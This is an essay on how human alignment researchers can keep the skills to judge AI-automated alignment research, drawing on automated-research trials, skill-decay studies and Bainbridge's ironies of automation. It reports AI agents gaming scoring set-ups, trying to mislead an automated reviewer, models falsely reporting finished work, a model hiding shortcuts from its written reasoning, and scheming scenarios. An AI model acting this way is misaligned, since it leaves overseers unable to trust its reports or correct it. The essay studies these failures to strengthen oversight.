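# Keeping human alignment researchers skilled as AI takes over research

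## AI systems now do alignment research that people must still judge

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Until recently people did all of this work, from coming up with ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems now do a growing part of it at the companies that build them, but those companies still rely on people to judge the results and step in when something is wrong. Researchers will need to stay skilled enough to do this once they no longer do most of the research themselves. Aviation and medicine have faced their own versions of this problem.

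### A study, and who does what in it

Sycophancy, a common fault of chatbots, makes a good small example. A language model answers a factual question correctly; the user replies "Are you sure?" and suggests something else; the model drops the right answer and agrees. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from August 2026, reproduce a proposal for curing this. The recipe takes questions from a public collection and has the model answer each one. It adds a stock rebuttal, then has the same model write two continuations under different instructions, one that holds to the first answer and one that concedes. These pairs become training data for direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred text of each pair more probable and the other less, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. For each pair the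 training program minimizes

loss = −log σ( β log[π(h)/π₀(h)] − β log[π(c)/π₀(c)] )

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model in training and the frozen copy assign to a text, h is the answer that keeps the original position, and c is the one that gives it up. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a scaling constant, here 0.1. Training the model to keep its position on these questions is meant to make it do so on others too. Only tests can show whether it does. The tests needed are sycophancy benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) and checks that the training has not damaged the model's mathematics or general knowledge.

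An experienced reader of the proposal would soon ask what happens when the model's first answer is wrong. Unless those cases are filtered out, the proposed method trains the model to be stubborn as well as honest, and the published abridgement doesn't describe such a filter. Spotting this problem takes evaluative skill, which is the ability to tell sound research from flawed research and explain the flaws.

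In automated alignment research, AI systems propose, run and write up alignment work, while people set goals or review results. In the system that Chen and colleagues built, people chose the faults to work on, wrote the rules and picked the benchmarks. They read about 25 test items and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark before accepting it. Agents did nearly everything after that. Four of them searched the literature and compiled a survey. Five more, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey, ranked a few candidate ideas, wrote up the best one as a short paper and coded it. Each experiment trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the results, and the agents studied one another's results before trying again, for up to 48 hours.

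In this system, an agent writes its write-up before the experiment, and the software freezes it so that the agent cannot fit its reasoning to the result afterwards. AI also did most of the reviewing. One Claude monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another compared the code with the paper. There was little alternative, since the agents produced 1,601 methods, "far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them". People were left to design the tests and interpret the results.

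### Two trials at Anthropic

Four months earlier, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had described a trial on one problem, weak-to-strong supervision, which means getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, from 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher to 1 if it reaches its best possible performance. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, or 800 hours of agent time, for about $18,000.

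The 0.97 score did not carry over reliably to tasks the agents had not worked with. Their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but 0.47 in coding, and their second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. Some agents also gamed the set-up. One skipped the teacher and had the strong model pick the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually correct. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were right, but ran the code against tests instead. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them, and that people would have to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

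The August study went much further. It covered ten alignment failures, among them sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes). For every benchmark Chen and colleagues computed how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

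They then took the geometric mean over the three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero overall. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of pursuing the goal). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

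For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven failures. Chen's team implemented the ideas faithfully and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method outscored every human idea on all seven failures. On jailbreaks it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and on sycophancy it closed 26%, compared with 12%. On deception it closed 82%, and no human idea closed more than 68%. On prompt injection it closed 79%, and no human idea closed more than 15%. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4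 hours on average.

The conditions favored the agents. The researchers got one attempt and no feedback, while the agents got roughly 150 attempts per failure and saw the score each time. Because the scores are noisy, the best of 150 overstates how well the agents did. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at the leading laboratories might have done better. A second experiment tested more directly what people contribute. The agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, since both groups had read the same literature, most of it presumably written by people. But it suggests that on problems with a clear score, the agents no longer need an experienced researcher to choose their direction.

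The agents did need someone to build the tests properly. When one team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark to aim at, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. The check on other abilities was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the methods passed because the samples were too small to tell such a drop from chance. Chen and colleagues say this in an appendix, but a reviewer who read only the verdict "passed" would have missed it.

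Agents broke the rules in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, the agent created training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. An AI monitor caught the violations, but Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

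The April failure at production scale now looks less like a fixed limit. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5, an AI model slightly less capable than the one it was working on, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the released model with Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit measured only those ten failures, so it cannot show that the two models are about equally safe in general. Both trials used problems chosen because success could be measured numerically, and much of alignment research has no such measure.

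### How much of the laboratories' work AI does

Figures from the companies cover AI development as a whole, including alignment research. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, also according to the filing.

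Writing code is only part of research, and AI's share is lower when the measure covers more of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described a way to track how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from almost none in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction, still under human supervision (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). By a looser standard, which counts doing large pieces under close direction, Claude was involved in about 90% of the work. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August.

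Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is doing this too. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation of systems, so people are still part of the process.

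Outsiders can check little of this. The most serious attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. After 11 weeks of work, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

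Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew the subject well got more work out of Claude per instruction. At Anthropic itself, human review of code had become the slowest step by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

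### Judges who no longer do the work

Plans to automate alignment research still leave people to judge it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that AI must not go on to improve itself without human oversight, because alignment is still so uncertain. That oversight needs people who can recognize a bad study, which researchers have so far learned to do by running their own studies, including some that failed. If AI agents design the experiments, fix the bugs and interpret the output, experienced researchers stop using the skills their judgment depends on, and newcomers may never build them. Judging the work gets no easier, because an alignment result can look right for the wrong reasons. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial plants in 1983. In a study of its own staff,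 Anthropic has raised the question of how to maintain technical expertise. The link between doing alignment research and being able to judge it is still a plausible assumption, and most of the evidence for it comes from other professions.

AI could leave researchers without skills in two ways, which call for different remedies. Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. A researcher who debugged training runs for years and then left the debugging to Claude risks this. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work through which people learn it. Someone who joined the field in 2026 and has always had agents to run the experiments may have no earlier level of skill to recover. The first researcher can use practice as a refresher, but the second needs training from the start in hands-on research, which means designing, running, debugging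 and interpreting studies oneself with little or no AI help.

Neither loss will necessarily show in a researcher's daily output, which may well improve as AI tools improve. Detecting either loss requires measuring unaided performance, meaning how well the researcher does a task without AI tools.

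## The skills needed to check alignment research

Checking a study takes several largely unrelated skills, so a test of unaided performance has to target specific ones. Someone good at finding bugs may be bad at noticing that an argument assumes its own conclusion. People also learn these skills in different ways, and AI is taking over the work that develops some of them much faster than others.

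### What a reviewer has to be able to do

The most basic skill is reading code and data for errors. A training script may load the wrong version of a model, or the test questions may also appear in the training data. In Anthropic's April trial, one agent skipped the weak teacher. A trick like that takes only a few lines of code, and a reader will spot it only by keeping the experiment's purpose in mind. Programmers learn this skill mostly by debugging their own work, where they get feedback quickly because the program crashes or produces an absurd number.

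Statistical judgment means knowing how much of a result could be due to chance or selection. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a small language model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and tested monitors meant to discourage this. One monitor prevented near-total cheating in two of three training runs, and another did so in only one of three. Zhou and Tao decline to rank them. Even if one monitor had succeeded in all three runs and the other had failed in all three, the p-value would have been 0.1, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs succeed, and two of them put all three successes under the same monitor. Students learn to calculate p-values in a course, but the habit of asking how many runs there were tends to come later, often after they have failed to reproduce an exciting result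 of their own.

Knowing how experiments go wrong is harder to teach. Another of Zhou and Tao's monitors was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had distinguished cheating from honest answers reasonably well when it read the activity at the end of the model's code. During training, however, the software read the activity at a later point, after a fixed exchange in which the model said it had been truthful. The score at that point was near zero from the first recorded step, yet the model went on to cheat on more than 95% of the final test samples. The program ran without errors, and the near-zero score looked like success. People learn to suspect such errors by running experiments that fail. Reading papers is a poor substitute because papers rarely describe the failures.

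A reviewer must also check conceptual arguments, especially those that link what researchers measured to what they care about. A study of deception needs a definition of deception precise enough to test, and a reviewer has to judge whether the test would catch a model that deceived in some other way. Researchers learn to do this by writing arguments and having colleagues criticize them. Feedback is slow, and sometimes no experiment can settle whether an argument is right.

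Someone also has to combine the evidence into one judgment about safety. A company deciding whether to release a model may have dozens of studies, some of which conflict and many of which rest on the same assumptions. Few people have had to make such a judgment, and they learn little from the outcome, because a model that has behaved well for six months may simply not have been in a situation where it would misbehave.

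Reviewers never have time to check everything, so they also need to choose what to doubt. The August study, for example, had 1,601 methods, too many for anyone to read closely. Experienced reviewers check the results that look too good, or the steps that everyone treats as routine. They seem to learn this by remembering past surprises and by working with people who remember more of them. Like the rest of this account of how people learn to review, this is inferred from the nature of the work, not from experiments.

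Better skills would remove only some of the limits on human review. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. Training bears most directly on one of them, people's difficulty verifying work beyond their own expertise. It may also help with biased judgment and with reasoning about what would have happened under other conditions. But it won't give reviewers more hours of attention or make people with conflicting values agree.

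### A worked example from Google

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking. Google avoids penalizing a model when this text shows it planning a shortcut, but Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

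A careless reader who looks only at the 61% would wrongly conclude that the model took far fewer shortcuts, and might even recommend using the penalty on purpose. The 36.4% is a share of the shortcuts, but it is easy to misread as the share of tasks on which the model cheated.

An expert would first check what Google counted. The 61% refers to words in the model's reasoning. Such words can become rarer because the model takes fewer shortcuts or because it stops writing about them, and the penalty encouraged both. The expert would then check something the penalty did not act on directly, most obviously the finished solutions, where features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The model was probably taking more shortcuts while writing about them less.

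The next check is whether the figures are consistent. People easily shorten the result to "openly discussed shortcuts fell 61%", and a little arithmetic shows why that wording matters. The example assumes that the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of the run and didn't mention 112 of them. Both end-of-run columns use Google's figure of 36.4% unmentioned.

| Shortcuts | Start | End, if all shortcuts rose 26% | End, if mentioned shortcuts fell 61% |
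|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 888 | 801 | 346 |
| Unmentioned | 112 | 459 | 198 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,260 | 544 |

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features in the solutions, the model mentioned only about 10% fewer shortcuts than before, and unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. If the 61% figure described mentioned shortcuts, the total would have fallen by nearly half, which is hard to reconcile with the solutions. The model probably used fewer telltale words even when it discussed a shortcut. Unmentioned shortcuts increase in both columns, so their increase is better supported than the increase in the total, which depends on how well the features in the solutions track real shortcuts.

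Training might have changed the model's vocabulary even without the penalty. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, at least in this case. The main run was small and wasn't used in any released model, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. A careful reviewer would also read some of the "silent" cases to check whether the model had merely switched to milder words.

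Someone who knew the literature would have been suspicious from the start. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had warned in 2025 that penalizing a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). Reviewers can therefore learn by reading some of what they would otherwise learn from failed experiments, if someone has already made the mistake and written it up.

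### Research without an answer key

In Google's case, the solutions provided a fallback measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research where no reliable measure exists. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that automated alignment research could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI even if none of the AIs doing the research were trying to sabotage it.

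In one imagined scenario, AI agents of each generation work with people on aligning the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. A mistaken assessment would therefore put untrustworthy agents to work on every later generation.

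Some tasks in alignment research are what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp, meaning that they have clear criteria and experts agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people can still do some of them reliably, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong, so people approve bad work without noticing. One of these is deciding what a result implies about alignment. Developers can't place an advanced AI where it could do serious harm to see what happens, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over.

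Reviewers also need to be able to combine correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper, taken alone, divides those odds by three. If the papers are independent, the odds after all ten are 1 to 3¹⁰, or 1 to 59,049. But suppose the reviewer, after reading them all, still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the odds remain even. The probability of scheming is then about 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, which is nearly 3,000 times higher, even though no individual paper contains an error. Comparing the papers two at a time may not expose the problem, because groups of papers can depend on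 each other in ways that no pair does.

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to spot in AI research, partly because developers train AI to produce work that people approve of. Such training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

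The prediction that subtler AI errors will survive expert review rests more on argument than on measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite some worrying figures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But they accept that people can easily catch many such errors today. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests testing the prediction by giving safety researchers faulty AI work without warning.

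The claim that mistakes in alignment research could do serious harm is easier to defend. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to give it up. They had time to correct their mistake, but a company that releases a misaligned AI because of a faulty assessment may not. Bowkis and colleagues think skilled reviewers help, but doubt that choosing and training human judges better would be enough to prevent such a release. They put more hope in training AI agents to do the fuzzy work well.

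The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a related distinction in 2025 and was more hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He separates it from conceptual research, where neither method helps much and people can only think about whether a claim is right. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have judged fairly well in the past. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest.

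Under Carlsmith's scheme, Google's training run counts as checkable research, but a reader could still badly misinterpret it. An experiment helps only if someone notices that a measurement might mean something else and looks for a second measurement. Carlsmith's distinction is useful for deciding what to automate first, but reviewers still need judgment where experiments are possible. Bowkis and colleagues are more cautious than Carlsmith. They find fuzzy decisions inside apparently crisp work, such as which behaviors to look for when testing a model.

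### The case for letting the skills go

People may need to keep doing alignment research to stay good at judging it. Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If evaluation were much easier for everyone, people could stop doing research and lose little. Leike's claim may be true for people who have done plenty of both, but evaluation may be harder for someone who has stopped doing research or never started.

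Leike's more recent optimism has the same gap. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Leike writes that they will be able to understand its work because "it's our domain of expertise after all". But Leike also reports that over the course of 2025, Claude came to write almost all the research code and read most of the transcripts. The plan depends on expertise that people built up by doing the work they are now handing over.

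A stronger objection is that AI can also do the reviewing. In the August study, AI monitors caught the agents that broke the rules, and a good AI reviewer would probably catch the careless reading of Google's result, because the problem has been in the literature since 2025. Leike adds that where models lack research taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing), they can try many things, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones. Researchers also spend only a small part of their time on decisions that depend on taste.

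Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied to Leike that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. That protection weakens if one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of a field's research. Pfau also doubts that anyone can separate the judgment from the routine work and check only the judgment, because a model writing ordinary code constantly chooses what to plot and which patterns to point out. As models surpass human abilities, there are fewer human examples to learn good judgment from, so their training depends more on human approval, which is a less reliable guide.

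Pfau's point about shared mistakes is the best reason to keep human reviewers, though it doesn't rule out AI ones. Reviewing one company's model with another company's would help, at least to the extent that the two have different blind spots. But a person can check a flaw that an AI reviewer reports and has nothing in particular to check when it reports none, a problem that better AI reviewers won't entirely remove. Replication doesn't solve it either. Even if Google had repeated its training run twenty times and seen the hacking terms become rarer each time, the careless conclusion would have been just as wrong. Taste takes up little time, but one bad decision can spoil all the work that follows, as aiming at a single prompt-injection benchmark did in the August study.

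Pfau's claim that judgment is everywhere is also a problem for defenders of human review. If an AI makes too many small decisions for anyone to recheck them all, even skilled reviewers can only check a sample, so it becomes more important to choose well what to doubt. Reviewers also have to look at the code and transcripts themselves, because someone who reads only an AI's summary of an AI's experiment provides little independent checking.

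Some skills will become obsolete. In March 2026, the researcher David Africa predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work, such as running a standard test on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. Africa argues that AI advances fastest on tasks that are clearly specified and easy to check, with quick feedback and plentiful training data. Turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which lines of research matter both lack most of these advantages. Africa expected AI to roughly double what researchers could do on the first of these, without replacing their judgment within 18 months. As experiments become easier to run, good judgment about direction becomes more valuable because each decision determines more work. Africa therefore advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly implement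 things and to invest in senior researchers with good taste.

The August study complicates this because its agents did about as well without a human idea to start from, though people still picked the problems and built the scores. Africa also concedes that AI may be able to replace taste by searching through many possibilities, and that the evidence about strategic judgment is mostly that no one has claimed AI can do it.

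Even if Africa's forecast is right, the advice relies on senior researchers who developed their taste partly by implementing things. If the field stopped paying people to do that work, it would need another way to produce their successors. The main dispute is whether good judgment requires hands-on research or whether today's experts just happened to acquire it that way. If people can develop judgment through reading and discussion alone, the case for protecting hands-on work is much weaker.

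### Which skills to keep first

A skill deserves protection if mistakes in it have serious consequences, if AI reviewers are a poor substitute for people who have it, and if people are likely to lose it once AI does the research. Nobody has measured these things for alignment researchers, so any ranking of the skills is a judgment.

Reviewers first need to know how experiments go wrong. Without that knowledge, a reviewer of Google's run would have had no reason to look beyond the 61%, and little to apply the other skills to. This skill also seems to depend the most on running experiments, and so to be the most exposed to automation.

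Combining evidence from different studies ranks second among these skills. Mistakes here can lead directly to the release of a dangerous model, and an AI that helped produce the evidence is a poor independent judge of it. Knowledge of experiments ranks higher because someone who can't see what each study assumes is unlikely to notice that ten studies share an assumption. Few people are skilled at combining evidence today, so training more people to do it matters as much as preserving the skill.

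Choosing what to doubt ranks close behind, and will matter more as the volume of AI research grows. Checking conceptual arguments is no less important, and errors in it may be the hardest to catch. It ranks fourth only because people can keep practising it by writing and arguing, even after they stop running experiments.

Software can take on more of the statistical checking, such as recomputing a test or flagging a sample that is too small. Reviewers still need enough statistical judgment to ask what total a percentage was calculated from. Reading code line by line is the lowest priority, since AI already does much of it, and faster. But debugging is one of the main ways researchers learn how experiments go wrong, so they may need to keep doing some of it long after their employers stop needing them to.

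## How automation wears away the skill of the people who supervise it

Automation reached process plants long before it reached research. By the early 1980s, computers handled much of the plants' routine control, and operators who had once adjusted the process themselves spent more of their time watching it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why these operators tend to lose the skills their job still requires.

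### Bainbridge's argument

In Bainbridge's account, designers think of operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to do without them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators keep the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection. Operators monitor the automatic system, and when it fails they either take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators no longer use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controls may now handle the plant like a novice. Operators usually have to take over because something has broken and the plant needs unusual treatment. This requires above-average skill,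 but lack of practice is likely to have left them with below-average skill.

Diagnosing a fault raises the same problem, because an operator has to know how the plant behaves to work out a response to an unfamiliar situation. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Operators taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. In an early description of never-skilling, Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

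Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't get that time to prepare.

Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can monitor a display where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour before their attention lapses. An alarm can replace constant watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the computer is there because it makes some decisions better than people do, and faster than anyone can check, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if human judgment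 wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve them.

Bainbridge's first remedy is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion is "laughable", operators must have simulators to practice on. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of the process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No one can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training should cover general strategies more than set responses. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If a person has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. The "final irony" is that the most successful systems may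 need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get almost no experience from ordinary work.

Bainbridge drew on studies of operators but did not measure anyone's loss of skill, and some of the evidence is anecdotal. For example, managers at one plant had to be there at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields to argue that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Neither work includes an estimate of how quickly a supervisor's skill fades. Direct measurements come mainly from pilots and doctors, but psychologists have studied forgetting in general for more than a century.

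### How fast unused skill fades

Some of the first experimenters used themselves as subjects. One learned to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and retrained for 11 days. Another retested his typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, concludes from these early studies that people got worse but relearned the skill much faster than they had first learned it.

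The best-known summary of later research is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel reports that the average loss of skill grew from 0.01 standard deviations within a day of training to 1.40 after more than a year. A loss of one standard deviation moves a typical performer from the 50th percentile of the newly trained group to about the 16th. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (1.15 standard deviations against 0.75), and accuracy declined more than speed (1.02 against 0.33).

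These figures are less reliable than they look, because half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only about 2% from gaps of more than a year. The average loss was also larger after one to seven days (1.01) than after one to three months (0.65), perhaps because the studies used different tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) pooled 111 results from studies relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss, 0.38. In this analysis too, loss did not rise steadily with the length of the gap, but a regression that controlled for other factors linked longer gaps to greater loss.

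*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's analysis, is much larger, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that unused skills decline by 0.08 standard deviations a month in accuracy and 0.06 in speed. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. But the analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as surgical procedures, and long gaps in practice were still rare.

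Alignment research is mostly cognitive, which suggests that researchers would lose their skills faster. In Wang's analysis, people forgot most on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and few physical ones. Research is also complex, which may slow the loss. Wang found a loss of 0.26 for tasks with many distinct steps and 0.50 for tasks with few, and Tatel found a similar pattern in physical skills. People may retain complex tasks better because they take more effort to learn.

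How well someone first learned a skill probably also affects how long they keep it. A 1992 meta-analysis found that people retained more if they kept practising after becoming proficient, with a moderate effect of 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur's team could not confirm this, but 87% of their studies reported too little about the original training to test it. An experienced researcher may therefore keep a skill longer than someone who has just acquired it, though this is uncertain. More encouragingly, Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had even infrequent chances to perform the task during the gap.

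None of these studies tested whether scientists who stop running experiments can still recognize a bad one. The results make it likely that unused research skills fade, probably over months rather than days or decades, but they can't tell us how fast people lose the ability to evaluate research.

### A simple model of practice

A small model helps to show how forgetting and practice might balance. It is an illustration, and its parameters are invented. Let S be a researcher's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for the highest level attainable, and let h be the hours of hands-on research per week. Then

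weekly change in S = −δS + λh(1 − S)

The first term is forgetting: each week the researcher loses a fraction δ of the current skill. The second is learning, which is proportional to the hours of practice and to how much there is left to learn. Skill stops changing when the two terms cancel out, which happens at

S = λh / (δ + λh)

Suppose that λ is 0.01 per hour and δ is 0.02. A researcher who stops practising loses half of any skill in about 34 weeks, which is within the range that the 2025 meta-analysis found for physical skills. But forgetting could be much faster. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a curve to the 1998 results and estimated that half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. If all of a researcher's skill faded at the cognitive rate, δ would be about 0.10.

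| Hands-on hours per week | Long-run skill if δ = 0.02 | Long-run skill if δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who practises one day a week keeps most of the skill of someone who practises half the time if forgetting is slow, and about two-thirds of it if forgetting is fast. In both cases the first few hours of practice add the most skill, but this follows from the assumption that people learn more slowly as they approach the maximum skill level, which may not be true of real research.

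The decline would be easy to miss. With δ at 0.02, an expert who starts at 0.91 and cuts back to two hours a week is still at 0.74 after three months, 0.64 after six and 0.55 after a year. A newcomer who starts from zero and practises two hours a week reaches 0.44 in that year. Both are approaching 0.50, so in this model earlier expertise only delays the decline to that level. Research on relearning suggests the model is too pessimistic about the expert.

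The model also assumes that reviewing AI's work teaches nothing. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a different model, in which people learn from AI-assisted work, but far less than from working alone. Suppose an hour of review counts as a tenth of an hour of hands-on research. Thirty hours of review would then count as three hours of practice, and a researcher who also did two hours of hands-on work would settle at 0.71 instead of 0.50. Much of the disagreement about whether reviewers need to keep doing research depends on that fraction, which nobody has measured for alignment research.

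In practice, people hand over more work as AI gets better at it, so their hours don't stay fixed. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses both cases mathematically. If a person always delegates the same share of the work, skill settles at a single level, as it does here. If the share grows whenever the AI outperforms the person and shrinks whenever the person does better, two outcomes are stable: a skilled person who delegates nothing, and an unskilled one who delegates everything. A small difference in initial skill or reliance can determine which outcome occurs, and better AI makes the unskilled one more likely.

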